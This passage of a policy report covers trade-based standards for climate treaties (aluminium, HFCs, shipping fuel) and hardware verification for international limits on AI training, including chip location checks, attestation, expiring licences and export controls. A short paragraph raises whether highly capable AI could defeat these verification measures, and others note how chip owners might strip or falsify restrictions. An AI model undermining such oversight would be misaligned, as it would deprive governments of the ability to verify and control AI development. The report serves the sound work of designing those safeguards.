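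For shipping, Barrett suggested that ports supply hydrogen and that governments ban large container ships that run on anything else. As with ballast tanks, each country that imposed the rule would make it more attractive to others. For cars, Barrett thought plug-in hybrids could spread without a treaty, since drivers can still use ordinary filling stations, but that fully electric cars might need one. Electric cars have since spread widely without a treaty, helped more by much cheaper batteries than by an international standard.

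The method does not suit electricity, because countries trade little of it and so cannot threaten to stop buying it. Barrett proposed a treaty that would require carbon capture at every new coal-fired power station, but only once enough countries had joined. This threshold would remove the risk of going first, but countries would still be tempted to free ride, and Barrett accepts that governments would need a way to enforce participation.

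### How an aluminium treaty would work

Smelters make aluminium by passing an electric current through a bath of molten salt and aluminium oxide. The current enters through blocks of carbon called anodes, which combine with oxygen from the oxide and burn away as carbon dioxide. An inert anode does not react with the oxygen, so the process releases oxygen instead of carbon dioxide.

In a 2024 article in the Taipei Times, Barrett, Stiglitz and the economist Noah Kaufman suggested a treaty that would require its parties to switch to inert anodes and import aluminium only from one another. They put the industry's share of global greenhouse gas emissions at about 2 percent. Aluminium was already Barrett's leading candidate in 2008. Twelve countries then made 82 percent of it and ten companies made more than half, so a treaty would need relatively few signatures.

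In a hypothetical example, a country exports all its aluminium, and inert anodes would add $100 to the cost of each ton. If it stays out of the treaty, it can sell only to other non-parties, who can demand a discount. The discount grows by $20 a ton for every tenth of the world's import market that joins. When countries with 30 percent of imports have joined, the exporter loses $60 a ton by staying out but saves $100, so it stays out. When countries with 60 percent have joined, it would lose $120 by staying out, so it does better by joining. The tipping point is half the import market. The example suggests that a minimum participation rule for aluminium should count members' imports rather than their production.

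An import ban has much less effect on a country that uses its own aluminium. China makes more than half of the world's new aluminium and uses most of it at home. Members could pressure China by also banning cars, cans and window frames made with metal from non-parties, but customs officers would then have to trace the metal in each product. The Montreal Protocol's parties gave up on a similar ban for circuit boards.

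To check the metal itself, customs officers would need to know only which country it came from. Aluminium made with an inert anode looks the same as any other, so each government would have to inspect its own smelters, which are large and few. Scrap would be harder to control. Remelting it causes 95 percent less greenhouse gas than making new aluminium, so a treaty should encourage recycling. But an exporter outside the treaty could melt down new metal and sell it as recycled, much as smugglers did with CFCs.

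Inert anodes would also leave most of the industry's emissions unchanged, because they come from the power stations that supply the smelters. Barrett's 2008 paper considers requiring smelters to use electricity made without emissions. That would reduce emissions more, but countries with coal-powered smelters would find it much harder to accept.

### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the Montreal Protocol's parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and amended the treaty to phase down HFCs. The amendment took effect in 2019.

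The Kigali Amendment extends the Montreal Protocol's bans on trading chemicals with non-parties to cover HFCs. These bans start in January 2033, provided that at least 70 states have ratified the amendment. More than 150 had done so by the end of 2024.

Barrett, Kaufman and Stiglitz present Kigali as proof that the method already works for climate. They argue that the trade measure makes ratification in every country's interest, and cite the strong support from both parties in the US Senate. The trade threat could have mattered years before 2033, because a company that builds a refrigerant factory expects to run it for decades and does not want to lose its export markets during that time.

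However, governments had other good reasons to ratify. They already belonged to the Protocol, and rich countries were helping poorer ones with the cost. American companies were selling replacements for HFCs. In December 2020, almost two years before the Senate approved the amendment, Congress had passed a law to phase down HFCs, so the United States would have made most of its cuts anyway. The trade measure may have helped win Senate approval, but it was not why Congress restricted the gases.

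*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* compares emissions in countries that took part in a treaty with a weighted average of countries that did not. It finds no detectable effect from Kyoto or from the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own targets. But HFC emissions fell sharply among Kigali's participants. The paper attributes the difference to Kigali's trade measure, a targeted penalty that Kyoto and Paris lacked.

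The comparison makes it less likely that treaties merely attract countries that were going to cut emissions anyway. But no country had yet lost any trade under Kigali when these emissions fell, so the effect must have come from the expectation of a ban or from something else, such as funding or the supply of substitutes. HFCs are also much easier to replace than fossil fuels. A clearer test will come shortly before 2033. If the expected ban motivates countries, the remaining ones should hurry to join then, and those that trade most in refrigerants and cooling equipment should join first.

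### A fuel standard for ships

Shipping produces about 3 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the IMO's members unanimously agreed to bring shipping's emissions to net zero by about 2050, and in April 2025 they approved draft rules called the Net-Zero Framework. The rules would cover ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which emit 85 percent of international shipping's carbon dioxide (IMO 2025).

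The rules limit how much greenhouse gas a ship's fuel causes per unit of energy, counting both its production and its use. Gabbatiss (2025), in *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*, describes two targets. The easier one rises from a 4 percent cut in 2028 to 30 percent in 2035, and the harder one from 17 to 43 percent. Owners must pay $380 for each ton of greenhouse gas above the easier target and $100 for each ton between the two. Owners who do better than the harder target can sell their surplus to others.

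Suppose a ship causes 10,000 tons of emissions in 2028 and its owner has done nothing to clean up its fuel. The owner pays $380 a ton for the first 400 tons and $100 a ton for the next 1,300, or $282,000 in all. Producing and burning a ton of fuel oil causes a little under four tons of emissions, so the charge adds just over $100 to the price of a ton of fuel.

S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) lists fuel prices in Singapore for the previous month. Fuel oil cost $484 a ton. The same amount of energy cost $692 from a blend with 24 percent biofuel and $1,897 from sustainable methanol. In 2028 our owner would therefore save money by paying the charge instead of buying the blend. By 2035 the charge would rise to nearly $480 a ton of fuel if the prices per ton of emissions stayed the same, making it much less attractive to pay. Researchers at University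 College London expected the framework to cut emissions to only 10 percent below their 2008 level by 2030, short of the IMO's goal of at least 20 percent.

The framework would become part of MARPOL, so ports could apply it to ships from countries that had not accepted it. The same rule made the ballast standard hard to escape. The part of MARPOL that the framework would amend has 108 parties, with 97 percent of the world's merchant tonnage. Unlike the ballast standard, the framework would let owners pay instead of complying, and it would regulate something inspectors cannot see. Methanol made from natural gas can be identical to methanol made with renewable electricity, so inspectors would have to rely on certificates from the fuel's producers.

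### American threats against the framework

The United States left the April 2025 talks midway, and the framework passed by 63 votes to 16. The EU, China, India and Brazil voted for it, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers voted against. Pacific island states were among 25 that abstained, because they wanted a charge on all emissions.

The members were due to adopt the framework formally in October. A week before the vote, the American secretaries of state, energy and transportation said they were considering retaliation against countries that supported it. The measures they listed included higher port fees and sanctions on officials. Shakil and Baertlein (2025) report that the secretaries also threatened to restrict visas and to bar ships registered in those countries from American ports.

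On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed to adjourn the talks for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, and would have failed if four of its supporters had voted against it. China, India and Kenya had approved the framework in April but now supported the delay, according to Dialogue Earth. So did Panama, which has one of the world's largest ship registers and much to lose if American ports turn away its ships. Japan, Greece and Cyprus, all major shipping nations, abstained.

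The draft had not changed since April, so the threats are a likely reason for the change in votes. Some delegates told Argus that "outside pressures" mattered more than concerns about the text. But the April vote only sent the draft forward for adoption, and some governments may have supported it then while saving their doubts for later. Supporters also had to worry that a narrow win would be overturned, because states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can do this by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive.

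The ten-country example shows how little pressure may be needed to block adoption. With closed ports, each country that stayed out lost 1 for every country that acted, and the tipping point was 6.5. Suppose one large country refuses to act and punishes every country that does. Before the punishment is counted, each of the other nine gains 1.5 by acting if it expects the other eight to act. A punishment of 1 raises the tipping point to 7.5, so each country would act only if it expected all eight others to do so. If the punishment is more than 1.5, the only equilibrium is that no country acts.

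An access rule can also provoke this kind of opposition. If the framework took effect, American ships would have to meet it in other countries' ports whether or not the United States accepted it. A country can stay out of an ordinary emissions treaty it dislikes, but the United States could avoid this rule only by preventing its adoption.

The United States could have closed its ports to ships from a few small states, as it threatened, with little harm to itself, but closing them to ships from Panama, Greece, Japan and China together would have disrupted much of its own trade. The threatened governments would therefore have been fairly safe if they had all held firm. Each had to decide without knowing how many others would, so they faced a coordination problem of their own, and voting for a delay was an easy way to avoid the risk.

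The United States used access to its ports to spread the tanker standard, and in 2025 it threatened to use the same access to block another standard. This supports the view that American market power was a major reason the tanker standard spread in the 1970s. It also means that a tipping point does little to protect a standard before the standard takes effect, when shipowners have not yet bought the equipment and governments lose nothing by waiting.

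### The talks in 2026

After a meeting in May 2026, the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, described the talks as "back on track", and members planned to resume the adjourned session on 4 December. By September, the shipowners' association BIMCO (2026) thought the disagreements were so large that it doubted whether all members still supported the 2023 goals.

The adjourned session did not resume in December. Dominguez explained that forcing a decision that divided members would make the later work on guidelines and certification harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Members instead agreed on the outline of a new text, under which the rules would enter into force in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030.

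Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces the two targets with a single one that splits in two at some later date, and leaves the size of the cuts open. Owners who miss the target could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into a fund, and might earn a return, which would reward some of them for missing the target. The EU, China, Brazil and the small island states still preferred the original framework.

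Members will discuss the new text in April 2027. The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions* gives 15 October 2027 as the earliest date for resuming the session, which members voted to adjourn two years earlier.

Shipowners have meanwhile had to order ships without knowing what the global rules will be. Dominguez noted that many were still ordering ships that can run on two fuels, but others were ordering conventional ones, which may burn oil for decades. Biofuels made up 1.2 percent of the fuel that ships reported using in 2025. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants one set of global rules and says companies need certainty before they invest billions in new fuels.

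In Barrett's theory, a standard needs only enough ports to pass the tipping point. The IMO can decide by vote but prefers consensus, which gives determined opponents more influence. The EU already has its own fuel standard for ships and could try to start wider adoption, as the United States did with double hulls in 1990, by joining with a few large trading partners. Those partners would probably face the same American threats.

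### Estimates for border taxes and climate clubs

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025) estimates how much trade measures could achieve across whole economies. It uses 2014 data on trade, production and emissions for the EU, 13 other major countries and five groups of smaller ones, and divides output into 18 industries. It measures how much each government cares about climate change by its existing environmental taxes.

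They compared two policies. A carbon border tax charges importers for the emissions from making foreign goods. In a climate club, which the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015, members charge an agreed carbon price at home, trade freely with one another and put tariffs on countries that stay out. The table compares each policy with the best possible outcome, in which every country charges $156 per ton of carbon dioxide. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

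| Policy | Cut in global emissions | Share of the best possible cut |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon border taxes | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Club started by the EU | about 14% | 33% |
| Club started by the EU and the United States | 18.6% | about 45% |
| Club started by the EU, the United States and China | 28.0% | 68% |

The border taxes have little effect even though Farrokhi and Lashkaripour assume that every government sets them at the best level for itself. Each foreign company pays a rate based on the average emissions of its industry in its country, so a company that cleans up its own factory pays the same as before. The taxes do not apply to goods that are not traded internationally. They also reduce demand for fossil fuels, which makes these fuels cheaper and encourages countries without a carbon tax to burn more.

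The club does better because its tariffs press governments to tax carbon at home, which affects every company. Every country joins in all three versions, so none has to pay the tariffs. This is partly because Farrokhi and Lashkaripour set the club's carbon price at the highest level at which every country still prefers to join. That price is $53 a ton if the EU and the United States start the club and $89 if China starts it with them, both far below $156. As with the Montreal Protocol, the value of the trade at stake limits how much members can demand.

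One of Barrett's doubts about economy-wide sanctions does not apply in the model. The club's tariffs are those that benefit its members most, by forcing outsiders to sell more cheaply. Members therefore have a reason to impose them, whereas in the ten-country example a trade ban hurts both sides equally.

But these estimates assume that the founders are committed to the club from the start and that outsiders can retaliate only with tariffs. In 2025 the United States threatened visa restrictions and sanctions on officials over a charge that would have cost the shipowner in our example an average of $28 a ton in its first year. For now, it is not realistic to expect the United States to help found a club that would impose a price of $53 a ton on its whole economy. The estimate for the EU alone is more relevant, but it assumes that the United States would respond to European tariffs by joining.

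### Conditions where the method worked and where it stalled

| Condition | Ballast tanks and CFCs | HFCs | Ship fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| American support | Yes | Yes, and it ratified in 2022 | No, it threatened supporters |
| Low cost compared with the trade at stake | Yes | Probably | No, methanol cost about four times as much as fuel oil |
| Compliance that inspectors can check | Mostly | Mostly | Only through certificates |
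| Sellers of the old product can supply the new one | Yes | Yes | Not most oil exporters |
| Loss of access for outsiders | Yes | From 2033 | Yes, once in force |

The ship fuel framework had the access rule and, in April 2025, the support of most states, but these were not enough. With so few cases, it is unclear which of the missing conditions mattered most, and they are probably connected. Segregated ballast cost less than 4 cents a barrel, too little to justify a trade war. The Net-Zero Framework would have collected $11 billion to $12 billion a year at first and gradually reduced the market for marine fuel oil, so oil exporters had much more reason to fight it.

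## Chip and data-center standards that could support limits on AI

Proposals for AI restraint, meaning an agreed limit on developing or running the most capable AI systems, focus mostly on hardware because it is easier to inspect than software. An AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters. A file with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fits on a single 2-terabyte disk, and copying it leaves nothing for an inspector to count. Inspectors would have the same problem with software as with clean methanol, which they cannot tell from methanol made with natural gas. Training the model, however, takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months in a building with a large power supply, and inspectors can see this equipment as they can see a ballast tank.

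### What counting chips can still limit

Suppose governments agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, the threshold California's 2025 frontier AI law uses to decide which developers it covers. A leading chip of 2023 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training program might use 40 percent of that. At that rate, a run at the limit would take 2.9 million chip-days, for example 32,000 chips for 90 days. With their cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes.

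A fixed limit weakens as training methods improve. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 32,000 chips would need 4,000 two years later and 500 after four years, even if chips got no faster. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported at the end of 2024 that it had trained a competitive model on 2,048 chips in about two months.

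Better methods also help the companies with the most chips, and in late 2026 these companies still train the strongest models on very large clusters. A limit on computing can therefore hold back the most capable systems, but it cannot keep a particular capability out of reach for long unless governments keep lowering the limit. Each reduction extends the rule to more clusters, including smaller ones.

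A trained model also does better on hard problems if it computes for longer before answering, or if many copies work together, so a company could stay under a training limit and still get much stronger results. Training has changed too. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that succeed, so much of the computing consists of running the model. This makes it harder for an inspector to tell training from ordinary use.

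Every copy of a model needs chips to run, so counting chips limits deployment as well as training. An agreement that covered only training would achieve less now than it would have in 2023. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks and covers both development and large-scale deployment.

### Location verification by signal delay

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates finding out where chips are from showing that known chips are not doing a large training run. To check a chip's location, a trusted server can send it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns while the server times the exchange. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond of sending the number came from at most 100 kilometers away.

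Network congestion can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply may be due to either distance or congestion. Measurements from several servers narrow down the chip's location.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, which is mostly what American officials need to know to stop smuggling, but it can't distinguish between nearby data centers or show who is using a chip over the internet. Governments would also have to inspect a declared data center in person to confirm that a chip was there.

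Location verification is the most developed of these standards. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia has since built its own version. Well-resourced adversaries might still be able to falsify a chip's location, so governments should treat the result as one piece of evidence among several.

It is also hard to tell why a chip has stopped replying. If the world had 5 million AI chips and 2 percent broke down each year, 100,000 would stop replying annually for that reason alone, three times as many as the training run above needs. An agreement would therefore need a register that tracks each chip from the factory until an inspector has seen it scrapped. The register should start early, because reconstructing years of sales and resales afterwards would be slow and leave gaps.

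### Attestation

A location check depends on evidence that the reply came from the right chip, which attestation provides. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and publishes a matching public key. When the chip starts up, it calculates a short fingerprint of its internal software and signs it with the secret key. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the software. Anyone with the public key can then check which chip it is, how its owner has configured it and whether its software is genuine.

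Chip companies already sell attestation for another reason. A bank that rents chips in another company's data center wants to know they are genuine before sending them confidential data. Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software also uses attestation, but only on the company's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Voltgrid News.

Attestation shows which software is running but not what the owner is using it for. The same program can train a small model or an enormous one. The checker also has to trust the manufacturer, which created the keys and could in principle sign a false statement.

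### Records of chip use

To find large training runs, inspectors need a record of what the chips have computed. In one approach, the chip or a device beside it signs a short certificate for each job. The certificate might contain the number of operations, a fingerprint of the program and the number of chips involved. The developer keeps the full details. Inspectors later rerun a random sample of the work and check whether the results match the certificates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* analyzes both the certificates and the partial reruns.

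Inspectors need records of most of a data center's computing, but they can check those records by re-running very little of it. A center with 100,000 chips provides 36.5 million chip-days a year. A training run at the limit of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.9 million of them, or 8 percent, so inspectors could not rule out such a run until they had records for more than 92 percent of the year's computing. If the operator disguised a forbidden run as other work, the records for 8 percent of the chip-days would be false. Inspectors who re-ran 40 randomly chosen chip-days would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one with a false record, and would use about a millionth of the center's annual computing.

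The difficulty is recognizing a false record. The same calculation can give slightly different numbers on different chips, so inspectors would need to tell harmless differences from those caused by falsification. Re-running a job also requires the model and its data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets, so the check would probably have to take place inside the data center, on machines that both the company and the inspectors trust. These methods are still at the research stage.

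### Licenses that expire

Governments could also require chips that work only with a valid license. Each license allows a fixed amount of use, which the chip counts. When that runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner enters a new license signed by the licensing authority. A license is a short piece of data that somebody could deliver by hand, so the chip needs no internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this offline licensing and describes it as worth pursuing now, partly to reduce near-term risk.

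With this method, the authority could stop a chip by refusing to renew its license, without an investigation or seizure. If licenses lasted 30 days and expired evenly through the month, half of all chips would stop within 15 days of the authority ending renewals, and the rest within 30. But the same chips might be running a hospital's records or a bank's fraud checks, so the authority would need separate licenses for different uses and a way to check how each chip was being used.

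Deciding who signs the licenses is harder. If one government issued them all, it could switch off everyone else's computers. If ten states had to sign each license, any one of them could do the same by refusing. If one signature out of ten were enough, each state could license itself. Requiring six signatures would avoid these extremes, but five states could still stop the chips of the other five.

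No government yet requires licenses to operate advanced chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives and a physicist by training, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The system would verify a chip's license before the chip could connect.

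### Limits on links between chips

A large training run needs fast links as well as many chips, because the chips have to combine their results after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, this could mean sharing 2 terabytes each time. That would take 2 seconds over links that carry 1,000 gigabytes a second, but 200 seconds over links that carry 10. If the calculation for each step took 20 seconds, chips with the slower links would spend about nine-tenths of their time waiting.

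*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends work on offline licensing and on "fixed set" mechanisms, which let each chip exchange data at full speed only with a preset group of other chips. A group of a few hundred might be large enough to run a large model for customers but too small to train one in a reasonable time. Most owners would hardly notice the limit, and nobody would have to inspect their computations.

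Experience with slower links is discouraging, though. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used were H800s, whose links Nvidia had slowed to comply with American export rules, and DeepSeek adapted its software to them. Researchers are also developing training methods that need less communication between chips. A limit might therefore have to be severe to work, but that would also hinder running the largest models, which need many chips just to answer a question.

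### Data centers built for inspection

Inspectors could learn much without relying on the chips. A power meter shows roughly how much computing a building could be doing, whatever its owner reports. A monitoring device on the network cables shows how much data groups of chips exchange, which helps distinguish a large training run from work for thousands of separate customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers network taps and other sensors, as well as checks that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs.

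A data center is easier to inspect if its designers plan for inspections. They can number the position of every chip, route the cables through a few accessible points and leave a secure room for the inspectors' own computers. Making these changes later would mean shutting down part of an expensive building. MARPOL likewise set stricter requirements for new tankers than for existing ones.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises tracking chips rather than data centers. Owners can move chips to another building, so inspecting declared centers does not account for chips elsewhere. But a register of chips does not show what they compute, so an agreement would probably need both a register and inspections. Most of the equipment is ordinary, but governments still lack a way to interpret its measurements reliably enough to support an accusation against another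 state.

### One device with rules that can change

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposes combining several of these functions. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor that monitors the chip's instructions and data transfers. This processor could prove to outsiders, without revealing the model or the data, that the chip was following an agreed rule. In an interlock design, it could also block a job that broke the rule.

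The rules are software, so governments could change them without replacing the chips. They might begin by limiting the number of operations and lower that limit as training methods improved, which would deal with the main weakness of a fixed limit. They could also limit the size of training data sets or require a license for certain uses. Whoever controlled the updates would control the chips, so the parties would have to approve each update together.

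*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes these devices as conceptual. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider several ways to implement them, including changes to software and firmware (the basic software built into a chip), retrofitted hardware, and new chip designs. Software is the quickest to install, while a new chip takes years to design.

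A rule for new chips would spread faster than the ballast standard did, because the number of AI chips is growing much faster than the tanker fleet. If the world's stock doubled every year and nobody scrapped any, chips made under the rule would make up three-quarters of the stock after two years. However, the other quarter would be all the chips that existed when the rule began, which a government could already have used for large training runs. Better training methods would make those chips even more useful. An agreement would therefore need retrofits or inspections for older chips.

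### Preventing a training run or revealing it

Segregated ballast tanks kept oil out of the ballast water even when nobody was monitoring the ship. Most of the standards above would instead reveal what an owner had done, as a meter on a tanker's discharge pipe would.

| Standard | Effect on a forbidden training run | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Reveals roughly where the chips are | In early commercial use |
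| Attestation | Reveals which chips and software are present | In use on the newest chips |
| Records of chip use | Reveal the run | Research |
| Inspectable data centers | Reveal the run | Equipment exists, methods need work |
| Expiring licenses | Stop the run when they lapse | Proposal |
| Limits on links | Slow the run down | Milder versions tried |
| Flexible guarantees | Reveal or block the run | Concept |

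The standards closest to use only provide information, and that information falls far short of what the parties to an agreement would need to know. Better evidence would also help only if governments were prepared to act on it, as with the limits on oil discharges.

Expiring licenses and link limits are more like ballast tanks, but a tanker owner has no reason to remove the tanks. The owner of a restricted chip would gain by removing the restriction at any time in the chip's life, if the forbidden training run was valuable enough. The owner may also be able to alter the software the chip depends on, while changing a ship's hull is slow and conspicuous. Equipment that prevents a run would therefore still need seals, attestation and occasional inspections.

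These protections also have to keep working as AI improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the question of whether highly capable AI could make verification ineffective. AI systems are already good at finding flaws in software, which helps both attackers and defenders. Safeguards should therefore be updatable after sale, which raises the earlier question of who controls them.

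### The US Chip Security Act

Location verification is the only one of these standards close to becoming law, and its purpose is to stop smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton's original Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The bill later became less demanding. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's (2026) *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism".

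For that mechanism, the department could choose timed signals or on-site audits instead of something built into the chip. A draft from July 2025 also allowed an American company to certify that all the chips under its control were accounted for. Rehman objects that the bill makes inspections optional and calls only for "periodic" ones, even though nuclear inspectors have long valued short-notice visits.

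The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing. Foster's account is easy to believe because Nvidia was already offering customers software that estimates a chip's location.

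Senate and House leaders then agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last approval needed came on 3 December from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee. House Republicans had published the defense bill's text by 9 December. The bill tightens the limits on chip sales to China, according to *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (RIA Novosti, 2026), but that short report does not mention tracking, so it is unclear whether the tracking requirement survived.

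Even if it did, the act would be only a first step toward a standard for AI restraint. It checks whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, but not what the chip is being used to train. It also applies only to chips that leave the United States, and the information goes to the American government. An agreement with China would have to treat both countries alike, as the ballast standard did, so chips in Texas would have to be checked as well as chips in Malaysia.

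Campaigners for location verification present it as good for trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that it would let officials approve more sales, because without it they must either block many legitimate exports or accept some smuggling. The group also says that timed signals protect customers' privacy, which is plausible if the signals disclose only an approximate location.

### Nvidia's location software

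Nvidia announced its software in December 2025 as an optional service for data-center operators. Customers install a small program that reports the temperature, power use and condition of their chips. According to TechInformed, it also estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia told Wccftech that the software indicates which country a chip is in and contains no kill switch.

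On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will keep visiting customers to check that chips are where they should be.

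Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chips covered or explain what would happen to a neocloud that refused. The 100,000 chips are also few compared with the millions Nvidia has sold. But the change from an optional service to a condition of sale took less than a year and needed no new law or treaty. A sales executive at one of Nvidia's resellers in Malaysia told Martin that the company would adopt the software if that helped its customers get approval to buy chips. The reseller's motive is the same as a tanker owner's, since both value the equipment for the access it gives.

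A supplier with so much of the market can spread a standard quickly. The drawback for AI restraint is that a Chinese or European government would have to accept the program's results without checking them, because the program reports to the operator and to Nvidia and supports audits by the US Commerce Department.

### China's objections

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator noted that American lawmakers were calling for tracking features in exported chips, and cited claims that the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to gain access. A few days later, its chief security officer argued against building in backdoors or kill switches because hackers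 could exploit them.

No public evidence shows that the H20 had a backdoor. The accusation also suited China's policy of encouraging its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the government may have been less alarmed than it appeared. Still, the Chip Security Act had been introduced two months before, and a government can worry about backdoors in future chips without having found one in current chips. American officials have had similar worries about Chinese telecommunications equipment.

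China also objects to the American bills as a whole. When Senate leaders moved to add them to the defense bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bills combine tracking with new limits on what China can buy, so Chinese officials have good reason to see location verification as a way of enforcing export controls against their country rather than as a neutral technical standard.

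Some standards would raise this objection more than others. A location check discloses little and cannot switch anything off. An expiring license lets someone else stop a chip, so China could accept it only if no other government could use it alone. Attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys, and each side would doubt keys that the other side's companies had created.

Equipment outside the chip may be easier to agree on. American and Chinese engineers could jointly design a network monitor or power sensor and build many identical copies. Each side could then pick some copies at random to take apart and others to install, so neither would have to trust a device it had no chance to examine. These devices would provide less information than a processor inside the chip, but both governments could trust the readings.

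## Control over access to AI chips

Unlike a tanker, which needs ports, an AI developer can deliver its product over the internet. But it needs large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies in a few countries can make. The governments of those countries could deny chips to developers that do not accept AI restraint.

### Who could withhold chips

A company such as Nvidia designs a chip and pays a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, to produce it. The foundry uses lithography machines to print the circuits onto silicon with light. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory next to it to supply data fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies instead of buying them.

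The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants to halt the development of superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty for this purpose, puts the Taiwanese foundry TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90 percent. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them. The memory and cloud shares below are mid-2025 estimates from the market research firms Counterpoint and Synergy.

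| What a developer needs | Main suppliers | States with most control |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands, United States |
| Fabrication of advanced processors | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 62%, Micron 21%, Samsung 17% | South Korea, United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia, a large majority | United States |
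| Cloud services of all kinds | Amazon 30%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | United States and the countries with the data centers |

The United States appears in every row because its export rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology. The Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS, extended this reach in December 2024 and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

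In one way, chips are easier to withhold than port access. A tanker refused by half the world's ports can still trade between the others, but a chipmaker needs every stage of the supply chain, so a refusal at one stage can stop production. South Korea or the Netherlands could severely disrupt chip production alone, while a single mid-sized country that closed its ports to dirty tankers would have changed little.

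But unlike a tanker, which needs a port on every voyage, a chip keeps working for years after it is sold. Suppose suppliers stop selling to a country that has a tenth of the world's AI chips. If 10 percent of its chips break down each year and the world's stock doubles each year, its share falls below 1 percent after three years, but it still has 73 percent of its original chips. If training methods also improved at the rate Epoch AI estimated, those chips could by then do as much as about sixteen times the original number could have done at the start.

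Withholding chips, like a fixed limit on training, is therefore much better at keeping a country behind the leaders than at keeping it below a particular level of ability. That is one reason the MIRI draft also restricts research into better training methods. Cloud access is easier to withdraw than chips, since a provider can close an account at any time.

### Software written for one maker's chips

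Nvidia's chips already benefit from a strong network effect. In 2007 the company released CUDA, software that lets programmers use its chips for general computing. Researchers wrote their programs for it, other companies built tools on it, and universities taught it. Each new user gives others a reason to write more software for Nvidia's chips. Developers who switch to another maker's chips have to adapt their programs and may find that the programs run slowly or that a tool they need does not exist.

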